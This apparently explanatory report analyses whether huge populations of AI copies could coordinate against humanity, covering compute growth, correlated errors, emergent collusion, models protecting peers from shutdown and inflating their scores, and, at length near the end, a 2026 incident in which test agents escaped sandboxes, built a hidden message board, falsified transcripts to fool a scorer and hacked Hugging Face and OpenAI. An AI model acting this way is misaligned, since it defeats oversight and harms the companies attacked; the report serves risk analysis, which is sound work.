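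The rows are not directly comparable. Karnofsky counts copies that can do any intellectual task, whereas Li and Bye count hours of agent work, which varies in quality. Li and Bye also count every chip in the world, though no single company owns them all. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* says that most AI computing probably goes to uses other than frontier AI.

Their projection may also be too early, because data-centre construction could delay the chips' use. There may not be enough customers for so many agents, either. Li and Bye calculate that if only a fifth of the computing power served paying users at current prices, AI companies would earn $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. If the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold annually, it will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027.

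Even if there were too few customers, the chips would still exist. Karnofsky considers a world that deliberately runs few human-level AIs and describes it, in the researcher Carl Shulman's words, as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". Anyone able to rent a lot of computers could fill them with copies, so the possible population depends on how much hardware exists, not on how many agents people have chosen to run.

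### How fast could the population grow?

*Effective compute* is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. If a new method does the same job with half the operations, effective compute has doubled although nobody has bought a chip. Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth from three trends:

- A dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power each year.
- Spending on AI hardware grows about 2.5-fold a year.
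- Better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result about threefold a year.

Multiplying these gives 11.25, which they round down to 10. After ten years of tenfold annual growth, effective compute would be ten billion times as large. That would be enough to run ten billion instances for every one that can run today, which is more instances than there are people.

They warn that uncertainty in the three factors compounds. If the yearly rates were 1.3, 1.5 and 2 instead, for example, effective compute would grow about 3.9-fold a year and roughly 800,000-fold in a decade. That is still enormous, but it is less than a ten-thousandth of the growth at the original rates. The spending trend looks especially hard to sustain. AI companies' capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and five more years of 2.5-fold growth would take it to nearly $100 trillion, not far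 below the world economy's current annual output. Spending could keep growing that fast only if AI made the economy much larger.

For this reason, Genewein and colleagues also give a conservative scenario in which spending doesn't grow. Better chips and algorithms would still cut the cost of a given piece of AI work to a quarter or less each year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years, $15,000 in eight and just under $1,000 in ten.

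Prices have recently fallen faster than that. Luke Emberson and David Roodman measured the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page reports that this cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. At that rate, the billion-dollar job would cost about $200 after six years.

The gap between fourfold and 13-fold makes a large difference over six years, but the two rates measure different things. Fourfold is an estimate of the underlying cost of computation. The 13-fold figure also reflects competition between sellers, and it measures the cost of reaching a benchmark score, which a smaller model may do without matching the original model at other work. Results also depend heavily on the benchmark. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one analysis in which prices fell by between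 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. In another analysis it cites, the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500, a set of competition problems, but only 3.23-fold on the harder AIME 2024, which is slower than even the conservative case.

The number of agents that the world's chips can run is a more direct measure of population. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, this number rose 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power rose only 2.6-fold. Running agents depends on memory and the connections between chips as well as on arithmetic, and new hardware has improved all three. If OpenAI's seven million workers of October 2025 grew 4.6-fold a year, they would number 300 million by spring 2028. Starting from the bottom of Epoch AI's interval would delay this to early 2030. Both dates are well before Karnofsky's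 2036. But they are extrapolated from a single year of growth, on the assumption that future models will need no more computation per task than GPT-5 did.

More advanced AIs may well need more computing power per copy. Genewein and colleagues point out that they could be much more expensive to run, and that this matters most in contests such as cyber-defence, where an older, cheaper model may lose to a newer, more expensive one. Developers could also spend new computing power on research instead of on running more agents. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* predicts that if demand keeps outgrowing supply, access to the best models will become more expensive and ordinary users will move to smaller ones. So it could become possible to run huge numbers of cheap agents well before it is possible to run as many of the best ones.

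### What is another copy worth?

A thousandth copy is most useful when the job divides into many separate attempts, one success is enough, and success is easy to recognise. Suppose each copy has a 5% chance of solving a problem and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of *k* copies succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^*k*

which is 40% for ten copies and more than 99% for a hundred. Brown and colleagues measured a real case in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024). A coding model that fixed 15.9% of a set of software bugs in one attempt fixed 56% when it had 250 attempts at each, with automatic tests to pick out the fixes that worked. Each further attempt added less than the one before. In fields without such tests, methods of choosing the best answer stopped improving after a few hundred attempts, even when a correct answer was somewhere in the pile.

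Large numbers of copies are well suited to looking for security holes, since an attacker needs only one way in and can tell at once whether it works. Genewein and colleagues cite an OpenAI project in which AI found, confirmed and drafted fixes for nearly a thousand holes in Linux, each of which would let a user gain greater control of the computer. The project helped defenders, but the same kind of search would also help an attacker.

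In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 agents running its Claude model had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. That is about 20,000 agent-hours, or roughly ten years of full-time work for one person.

The agents' share of the credit for the discovery is disputed. CNN reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told *The New York Times* that it had not trained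 Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them.

If Mestre is right about the guidance, the agents carried out the search, but much of the judgment about where to look came from people. More copies would then make such searches faster but would not improve the choice of where to look. As of early October, nobody knew what the enzyme system did. Finding out takes laboratory work, which another 950 agents searching a database could not have done.

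#### When every copy makes the same mistake

The calculation with the 5% chance assumed that copies fail independently. Copies of one model have identical weights, so they tend to find the same problems hard and to make the same errors. Statisticians have a formula for how much this costs. If *k* people or programs estimate something, and the correlation between any two of their errors is *r*, then averaging their estimates is only as good as averaging

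*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, ten copies are worth about 3.6 independent estimates, and a million copies are worth five. Past that point, adding copies achieves almost nothing, whereas one adviser with a different education could help a good deal.

Developers can vary the instructions, tools and information they give to each copy, which should make the copies' errors less correlated. Mixing models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and found that, on one set of questions, two models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong.

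Epoch AI's tests of models on its own work suggest some of the shared weaknesses. The group does much of the kind of work that an AI population would have to do well, such as planning research projects and writing up results. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks drawn from that work (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average score of 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The researchers designed the tasks to require gathering context, using tools and coping with untidy problems, which benchmarks often leave out.

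Epoch AI published a second round in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose from 65% in the first round to 82% about a month later, so the failures may not last long. Two Claude models also reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

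How the models failed matters more here than their scores. They reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. A second copy could make up for the reliance on first attempts by trying again. But the models also preferred their own output to better work by people, so copies checking one another's work would probably approve the mistakes that most needed correcting.

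#### Managing a million workers

Even workers who make no mistakes need organising. A trading firm that took on a million capable recruits at once would have to assign each one work, keep them from duplicating or undoing what others had done, and turn their output into something it could use. Karnofsky says little about how the hundreds of millions of copies he describes would manage this.

If each manager supervises ten others, a million workers need about 111,000 managers in six layers. That adds only 11% to the workforce, and the managers could be copies too. Passing information through the layers is a harder problem. A mistaken instruction near the top can send 100,000 agents in the wrong direction, and a discovery at the bottom may never reach the copy that needs it. Copies might handle this better than people because they can read quickly and start from the same information, but no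 one has tested this with anything close to a million agents.

The amount of coordination needed also depends on the task. Watching a million security cameras requires little, since each agent can work alone and report only what looks unusual. Designing a new weapon requires much more, and adding designers may not help if they all have to wait for the same experiment. In science as a whole, adding researchers seems to bring diminishing returns. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that maintaining the historical rate of improvement in computer chips had come to require 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

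Karnofsky's comparison of AI and human populations therefore oversimplifies their relative power. Three hundred million copies might far outdo human defenders at searching for software flaws, but design a new machine only slightly faster than three million copies could. Unlike ordinary companies, copies acting against people would also have to manage themselves without attracting attention.

### Backups and shared skills

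Copying would be an advantage even if the number of copies stayed small. Training each medical specialist takes more than a decade, but once an AI model has learned a skill, every copy of its updated weights has that skill too. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, and a connection of ten gigabits a second can transfer that in about 13 minutes.

Operators can copy an agent's memory as well as its weights, so they can duplicate it in the middle of a job and have each copy try a different approach. A human team can split up too, but its best member can't work on every part of the job at once.

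Genewein and colleagues also list sharing experience as an advantage, but this is harder for current models. An agent's weights usually don't change during a session, so what it learns stays in that session's text. The agent can save notes for others to read, or its developer can use the record for further training, but training takes time and can make a model worse at something else. A record of another agent's actions is also not always enough to learn from, because it may not show what caused the results. If developers solve these problems, millions of agents could each learn from different work and share the lessons. Epoch AI expects that they would then accumulate knowledge much faster than people do.

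Backups also make an AI harder to defeat. An army that loses an experienced pilot loses years of training, whereas shutting down an AI instance destroys at most its unsaved work, since the weights survive. An AI could therefore attempt things that would be suicidal for a person, provided that a failure did not alert people to the rest of the plan. To weaken it permanently, people would have to delete every copy of the weights or deprive the copies of computers, and both become much harder if copies are running outside the developer's control.

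Identical copies give defenders one advantage because they share faults, whether or not they share goals. A developer can study one copy in a laboratory and learn a good deal about all of them. A misleading message that fools one copy will often fool the others. People who found such a weakness could use it against a million copies almost as easily as against one, at least until the copies noticed and changed their instructions or weights.

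## Would many copies cooperate better than people do?

Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of copies could rival humanity only if they worked together. Large groups of people often fail to do this even when every member wants the same result. The economist Mancur Olson offered one explanation in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose that 1,000 equal firms would benefit from a change in the law, and that each dollar of lobbying brings the industry $5, which the firms share equally. If every firm spends $10,000, each gets back $50,000. But if only one firm spends $10,000, it gets back just $50, and a firm that spends nothing still gets its share of whatever the others achieve. Each firm therefore does best to *free-ride*, and if they all do, nobody lobbies.

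The outcome changes if a dominant firm takes 30% of the industry's gains. Each dollar it spends on lobbying then returns $1.50, so it will lobby even if it has to pay the whole cost. Sotala uses lobbying by large companies to show why small groups often do better than large ones, and adds that a small group can more easily make its members contribute.

Groups also struggle for reasons other than selfishness. People attach different meanings to the same words, and they talk slowly. Christophe Coupé and colleagues compared 17 languages in 2019 and found that speech conveys about 39 bits of information a second in all of them. A chief executive can't listen to 100,000 employees at that rate, so companies pass information up through layers of managers, who leave things out.

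### Would copies share a goal?

Olson's problem disappears if the members of a group care only about the shared result. Sotala suggests that copies of one AI could be like this. They would have no reason to free-ride, so nobody would have to enforce cooperation. Drawing on Carl Shulman's work on copied human minds, he adds that a copy might accept deletion as long as other copies survived.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* by considering self-preservation. An AI that tries to preserve its goals, rather than the instance that is running, has a reason to make copies of itself and even improved versions that share those goals. Bengio and colleagues expect collusion to arise most naturally among such copies.

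But identical weights do not guarantee identical goals. Two copies that each aim to keep *themselves* running are in conflict if there is room for only one. A copy may also aim to do its own task well, so if one negotiates for a buyer and another for the seller, the diligence they both learned in training sets them against each other. Even copies that start with the same instructions will read different documents and meet different obstacles, and after a day's work they may disagree about what to do next.

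Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested whether models cooperate more when they believe they are facing themselves. They used the public goods game, which turns Olson's problem into an experiment. In the two-player version, each player receives 10 points in each of 20 rounds and decides how many to put into a common pool. The experimenters multiply the pool by 1.6 and split it equally. If a player contributes *C* points and the two contributions total *T*, the player ends the round with

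(10 − *C*) + 1.6*T*/2

Each point a player contributes therefore returns only 0.8 points to that player. If both contribute everything, each ends the round with 16 points, and if neither contributes, each ends with 10. If only one contributes everything, the contributor ends with 8 and the free-rider with 18.

The researchers told four models either that they were playing another AI agent or, falsely, that they were playing themselves. When both players had instructions to put collective welfare first, the models contributed 0.4 to 2.8 points less on average if told they were playing themselves. When both had instructions to maximize their own payoff, they contributed about two to three points more. After the researchers reworded the prompts and stopped asking for reasons, all of these differences shrank to less than 0.7 points and some changed direction, so any tendency the models had to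 favor their own copies was too weak to persist across prompts.

Developers could train such loyalty into later models, perhaps without meaning to. Businesses want agents that work well in teams, and the obvious way to train them is to reward a whole team for its joint result.

Models may also side with one another without sharing weights. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* found that eight models from several developers acted to protect another model from shutdown, at rates of up to 99%, without being told to. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), some inflated a weak peer's scores to keep it above the threshold for shutdown. This is a problem for any plan to have AIs check one another. However, the models also resisted their own shutdown more strongly when a peer was present, whereas Shulman's self-sacrificing copies would resist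 it less.

### Faster communication

A ten-gigabit connection carries as much information in one second as speech does in eight years. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues count this as a collective advantage, since millions of AI instances could exchange information far faster than people can speak or write. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive might in effect talk to every employee, so an AI organization would need fewer layers of management than a human one.

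However, someone still has to read everything the agents send. If a million agents each send a 100-word report, the total is about 130 million tokens, far more than current models can keep in working memory. The executive could make copies of itself to read the reports, but those copies would then have to summarize them, which brings back a layer of management.

Current agents also mostly communicate in text. An agent working alone has its whole history in one place, but members of a team have to compress what they know into messages, which loses some of it. Identical models could in principle exchange their internal states instead, but developers would have to build the connections and probably train the models to use them.

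Sotala also expects copies to misunderstand one another less often than people do, because copies share the same concepts. Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this in *CooperBench*. They gave 652 tasks to pairs of coding agents, with both agents in a pair running on the same model. Each agent had to add a different feature to the same program, working on its own computer, and could message the other at any time. The two features were compatible but usually required changes to the same code. At the end, software merged the two sets of changes and ran the tests for both features.

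Pairs running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of tasks, around half the rate of a single agent that did both jobs. They left direct questions unanswered, broke promises about which code they would change, and wrongly predicted each other's plans. Sending messages reduced the number of conflicting edits but did not raise the success rate. So an agent can share its partner's concepts without knowing what the partner has just seen or decided. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. A few pairs divided the work sensibly, which often led to success, and Khatua and colleagues suggest that training could reinforce this behaviour.

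### Pooled learning

Copies have one way of sharing knowledge that people lack entirely. During training, a computer works out how a small change to each weight would reduce the model's errors on a batch of data. This list of changes comes from the *gradient*. Developers run many copies on different batches, average their gradients and apply the same update to every copy:

*w* ← *w* − *η*(*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₙ)/*n*

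Here *w* is the list of weights, *g*₁ to *g*ₙ are the gradients from the *n* copies, and *η* is a small number that sets the step size. Afterwards the copies are still identical, and each has learned something from all *n* batches, as if a thousand students had each taken a different course and all learned a little of every subject. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, considers this a major advantage of digital minds over brains.

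At two bytes per weight, one update to a model with a trillion weights is two terabytes. A ten-gigabit connection can carry that in 27 minutes, while speech would take about 13,000 years. Much of an update is redundant, so the gap in useful information is smaller, but no human organization has a comparable way to share information.

The method works only if the copies have the same weights, or nearly the same. Models from two different companies store information in different arrangements of numbers, so an update computed for one won't work on the other. They can still learn from each other's text, as people do. Copies of one model that are trained separately for different jobs will also gradually lose the ability to share updates.

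Pooling of this kind mostly happens while a developer is training a model. Copies acting against their developer would need suitable hardware and enough time to train on it. Otherwise, they would have to rely on shared notes.

Pooling also keeps the copies alike. Genewein and colleagues attribute the intelligence of human groups mainly to working in parallel and to the diversity that comes from specialization. They consider it an open question how much copies of one model can gain from working together. Prompts can give copies different roles, but the copies would still share many of the errors described in the previous section.

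### Could AIs trust each other by reading code?

AIs with different goals might still cooperate if each could be sure what the other would do. In the public goods game, each player gets 16 points if both contribute and 10 if neither does, but a player who contributes alone gets 8. People in this position sign contracts that courts enforce. With computer programs, one program can instead read another's code before deciding what to do.

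The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed this possibility in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). Consider a program that contributes everything if the other player's code is identical to its own, and nothing otherwise. If both players use it, each gets 16 points. Neither gains by switching to a greedier program, because the other player's program would then contribute nothing. But this rule is fragile, since one extra space in the code would end the cooperation.

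Patrick LaVictoire and colleagues found a sturdier rule in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (2014). Their program contributes if it can *prove* that the other player will contribute. Two such programs might seem bound to wait for each other forever, but a theorem of the logician Martin Löb shows otherwise. Let P be the statement "both players contribute":

1. If a proof of P exists, each program will find a proof that the other contributes, and so will contribute itself.
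2. So if P is provable, P is true, and the programs can prove this fact about themselves.
3. Löb's theorem states that any system able to prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P.
4. P is therefore provable, and both programs contribute.

The two programs don't need to be identical, so in principle AIs from rival developers could use this method.

Applying it to language models would be much harder. An AI would first have to know that the code it was reading was the code the other AI was actually running, and the other AI might gain by showing it something else. Special hardware can certify which program a computer is running, but the AIs would have to trust whoever controlled that hardware, and for now people control it. An AI would also need to see everything that shapes the other's behaviour, including its weights, instructions and memory. Checking that two sets of weights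 match is easy, but it shows only that the other agent is a copy, not whom it is working for.

Even with all of this information, nobody knows how to prove what a model with a trillion weights will do in a new situation, so for present systems, trust through code inspection remains mostly a mathematical result. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues think superintelligent AIs might escape such dilemmas through fast communication, tools for interpreting one another's workings, or better theories of decision-making.

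### Collusion without instructions

Human cartels can cooperate without proofs because their members deal with each other repeatedly, and a firm that undercuts its rivals today can expect them to retaliate tomorrow. AI agents can do the same. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which language models set prices for competing firms. No prompt told them to collude or retaliate, yet they quickly and consistently set prices above the competitive level. A prompt that stressed long-run profit sometimes led to prices higher than a monopolist would choose. Prices rose less when the prompt mentioned that cheaper goods sell in larger quantities. The models given the long-run profit prompt already knew this, so the wording seems to have changed how they approached the market rather than what they knew about it.

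Olson's observation about small groups seems to hold for AIs too. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that three agents that valued future profits raised prices by 36%, four raised them by 11% and five by only 3%. Differences between the agents often weakened collusion as well. A patient agent paired with a short-sighted one raised prices by 10%, and a language model paired with a simpler learning algorithm raised them by 2% to 8%, though two language models of different sizes still raised them by 21%. These results suggest that having similar minds is not enough to hold a large group together when its members' interests differ. Each agent had its own profits to pursue, so the results don't show how copies with a single goal would behave.

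Agents that can talk to each other may collude openly. *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents* describes simulated auctions with three buyers, three sellers and eight rounds of trading. All the models tested used a message channel to form cartels, agreeing on minimum prices and enforcing them.

Agreements between rivals can also collapse quickly. The testing company Andon Labs runs a simulation in which AIs manage competing vending machines for a year. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel there and that the price of bottled water had risen to $3. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a later test in which GPT-5.6 Sol could email its competitors, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, under a pseudonym. It proposed that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15. After the others agreed, it cut its own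 price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) summarizes.

In September, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 played four games without colluding, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). All three deceived their suppliers, so general honesty can't explain why they didn't collude. Four games are too few to show that newer models are less willing to collude.

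Collusion may be difficult to stop once it has started. In *Sticky Collusion* (2026), pairs of agents began to collude when a reward encouraged it and continued after the reward had stopped, even when the researchers told them it had. Replacing one agent did not stop the other from colluding. If the reward was still available, the remaining agent drew newcomers into colluding too, including newcomers running on different models. Wiping all of the agents' memories ended the collusion, but wiping only part of their memories often didn't.

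### When a team does worse than one agent

Collusion shows that agents can find a common interest without help, but getting useful work out of a team is harder, even when no agent has a reason to cheat. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) describes a simulation in which agents lost nothing by helping others and every agent was instructed to maximize the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. To find out why, the researchers automated one side of the agents' communication. Some capable models withheld information, although they gained nothing by it, and small rewards for sharing fixed this. Other models tried to help but did it badly, and explicit rules for communicating roughly doubled their performance.

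Whether a team of AI agents is worth using depends heavily on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations. Each team had the same total computing budget as the single agent.

| Task | Arrangement | Result compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Kim and colleagues) | A coordinator assigns and checks work | 80.8% better |
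| Web research (Kim and colleagues) | Agents talk directly to each other | 9.2% better |
| Planning in a game (Kim and colleagues) | All four kinds of team | 39% to 70% worse |
| Two features in one program (Khatua and colleagues) | Two agents exchange messages | About 50% worse for leading models |

Financial analysis divides easily into separate questions. In the planning game, each step depends on the ones before it, so splitting the work mostly gave the agents more to explain to each other. Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent succeeded more than 45% of the time. As models improve, they will exceed that rate on more tasks, although people will presumably give them harder ones too.

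In teams whose agents worked separately and then combined their answers, errors multiplied 17.2-fold by the final result, compared with 4.4-fold in teams where a coordinator checked the work first. A population of copies would therefore probably need some central control, which would give defenders an obvious target.

Equal budgets make the comparison fair, but they put teams at a disadvantage because each member can do less thinking than an agent working alone. An AI population with plenty of spare chips would not have this limit, but more computing power wouldn't fix every problem. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) summarizes a study by Cemri and colleagues of seven popular systems for running teams of agents, on more than 200 tasks. The teams often did barely better than one agent. About 42% of the failures came from poor specifications, such as unclear roles, and 37% from breakdowns between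 agents, such as conflicting assumptions. Adjusting the prompts was not enough to fix them. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) concludes that, for agents that serve users, anyone who proposes a team bears the burden of proof.

Most of these experiments used models that are now a year or more old, and few involved more than a handful of agents. Their results fit poorly with the case in which OpenAI's test agents coordinated and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, which the next section covers. Teams may be better suited to breaking into computers than to writing a program together, because they can easily divide up the search for a way in.

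### Weak alone, strong together

A person alone in a forest is not much more powerful than a chimpanzee. Humanity's power comes largely from people sharing what they know and acting together. If cooperation matters that much, AIs that were better at it might overtake humanity even if each copy were no cleverer than a bright person. This would strengthen Karnofsky's version of the argument, which doesn't require superintelligence.

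However, the comparison with animals exaggerates the likely gap between AIs and humans. Chimpanzees can barely coordinate, whereas humans already have governments, armies and the internet. AIs would also start out using human languages and software, so humans would have many of the same tools for cooperating.

Strong cooperation could also make the danger easier to study. If AIs get most of their power from working together, each copy may still be fairly weak when the group first becomes dangerous. A weak copy should be worse at recognizing a test, hiding its intentions or finding flaws in a monitoring system. As long as the copies communicate in ordinary language, people can record and read their messages. Abilities such as sharing internal states are unlikely to appear unless developers build them. The commercial pressure to do so could be strong, though, and people would find internal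 states much harder to read than messages.

If dangerous behaviour appears only in groups, studying individual copies will not reveal it. The collusion in *Sticky Collusion* formed between partners and ended when the researchers wiped the agents' memories, so a test of one agent with an empty memory could easily miss it. Developers would have to test whole groups, with memories intact, at roughly the size they planned to use. Collusion had nearly vanished at five agents in the pricing experiments, but that is little evidence of what a million copies trained to work as a team would do.

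## What happened when OpenAI's test agents coordinated and hacked Hugging Face?

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI was testing found a way to communicate that nobody had intended. Roughly 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August: OpenAI's technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). For the second, the three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization. They had a copy of the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning that agents wrote as they worked. OpenAI chose the dates they could study and could remove confidential details. It gave them free use of its models but did not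 pay them.

### The test

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a benchmark of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent has to use to obtain a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking because it wanted to see everything the models could do. It ran each agent in a *sandbox*, a restricted virtual computer without direct internet access, and meant each to work alone. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork and did not plan to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

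Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be attacked through the named flaw, and no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the tasks. Those 198 are 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join the discussion, and the typical participant came from a model that rarely gave up.

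### How isolated agents came to share a message board

Agents in all the sandboxes could download software from the same internal service, so the sandboxes were not completely separate. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that needed a missing file left a note on that service asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes on 13 May and began leaving their own. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet, partly by using what they had learned from the notes. Fortune (2026) dates the origins of the incident to 7 May, but the earliest May event in OpenAI's report is an agent's failed attempt to reach the internet on 8 May.

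Nobody had told the agents to do this, but their training had encouraged it. OpenAI gives some models a tool for dividing a task among several agents, and those models learn in training that working with other agents helps. OpenAI later reviewed its training records and found rare cases in which agents without the tool had improvised their own communication channel, and training had reinforced this behavior. The more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, became much more common over one of the training runs that produced the research model.

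On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to the shared service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym agents that were using the service as a message board. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. The test continued until the agents' heavy traffic crashed the service late on 4 July. Responders then found the break-in, took the service offline and rebuilt it, which wiped the board. According to OpenAI, the leaders of this response did not realize that the board existed or that it mattered. The company restarted its hacking tests on 7 July.

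Agents were communicating again by the following afternoon. The main board began at about 23:00 UTC on 8 July, when an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", one of them wrote in its reasoning. Wiping the old board had deleted its messages, but the research model retained what it had learned in training while earlier boards existed.

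Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that thousands of agents were on the board, but the records show about 1,200 of the tens of thousands taking the test.

### The attack

According to Greenblatt (2026), agents had worked out within four hours how to calculate the flag for any task without attacking the program. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks, but some had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automated scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not obtained through the named flaw. The agents spent the next several days trying to deceive this scorer, which OpenAI's version of the test did not have.

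The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues had an AI classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and only 21 wanted to help other agents.

On 10 July, an agent found 14 access credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, and shared them on the board. Early the next morning, a Saturday, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to release confidential data. Another agent did the same and posted instructions. Until then, about 20% of the agents on the board had been taking part in the attack. Over the next several hours, that share rose above 90%. At 16:07 UTC, an agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server for the first time. Less than 13 hours later,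 agents had administrator-level access to several groups of the company's computers.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped simultaneously. By early that morning, all eleven agents that Wijk and colleagues identified as the main coordinators were gone. Wijk and colleagues think an unknown outside process killed the agents, but nothing suggests that anyone was trying to stop the attack. The remaining agents carried on, and early on 13 July they downloaded Hugging Face's private source code. The company locked them out later that day. The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems only from 11 to 13 July. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) describes a six-day attack, but six days is about how long the new board had been active.

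The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories, and took credentials and some internal data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign that the intruder had tampered with the company's public models or datasets, and said the software it distributes was clean. The agents also broke into a customer's application on the cloud provider Modal and used someone's account at another company, which OpenAI does not name.

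### How long people took to notice

Hugging Face took about two days to detect and stop the intrusion, with help from an AI system that sorts through security alerts. It then used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days. The first models it tried refused because their safety filters could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own computers. When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, it did not know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected.

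By then, agents were working their way into OpenAI's internal network. An alert went off at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. Between those times, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took control of a server and then of the research cluster it belonged to. OpenAI connected this activity to the Hugging Face hack on 20 July, when the two companies found they were looking at the same stolen credentials, and the incident became public the next day. By 23 July, OpenAI had reportedly shut down all use of the research model's family, but on 29 July it found one more version still running.

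The July alert came 68 days after the first note and 22 days after the on-call staff had let the test continue. The agents' speed explains only a small part of this delay. An internal team had seen the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May, and responders saw the board again in June. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its summary of the findings, OpenAI says that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made this judgment in hindsight, about a system it has tuned to this kind of behaviour. An earlier alert could have prevented the breach only if the people who received it had stopped the test, which the responders in June did not do.

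### What the agents could do together

The board let agents with different tasks work together to get the scorer they imagined to accept a cheat. Wijk and colleagues conclude that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have made some of the group's progress, even if it had run for a very long time.

| Project | What agents achieved | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate the flags | A method that worked for every task | They believed the scorer would reject it |
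| Learn how scoring worked | The beginning of the command that starts the scorer | They never learned that nothing checked their transcripts |
| Falsify their transcripts | False entries in about 7% of those examined | They found no way to erase earlier entries |
| Swap test programs for easier ones | Easier versions, placed where the test might load them | No known case of the test loading one |
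| Search Hugging Face | Wide access to its systems | Nothing useful about the scorer |

Some of this was impossible for an agent working alone. An agent's run ended when it submitted an answer, so it could never see how scoring worked and then use what it learned. With the board, an agent near the end of its run could arrange for information to reach the others after it stopped. Agents could also hand over unfinished work. The agent that had started the main board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger allowance. The newcomer became an organizer and sent out about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Nine of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random had received work from it, directly or through others.

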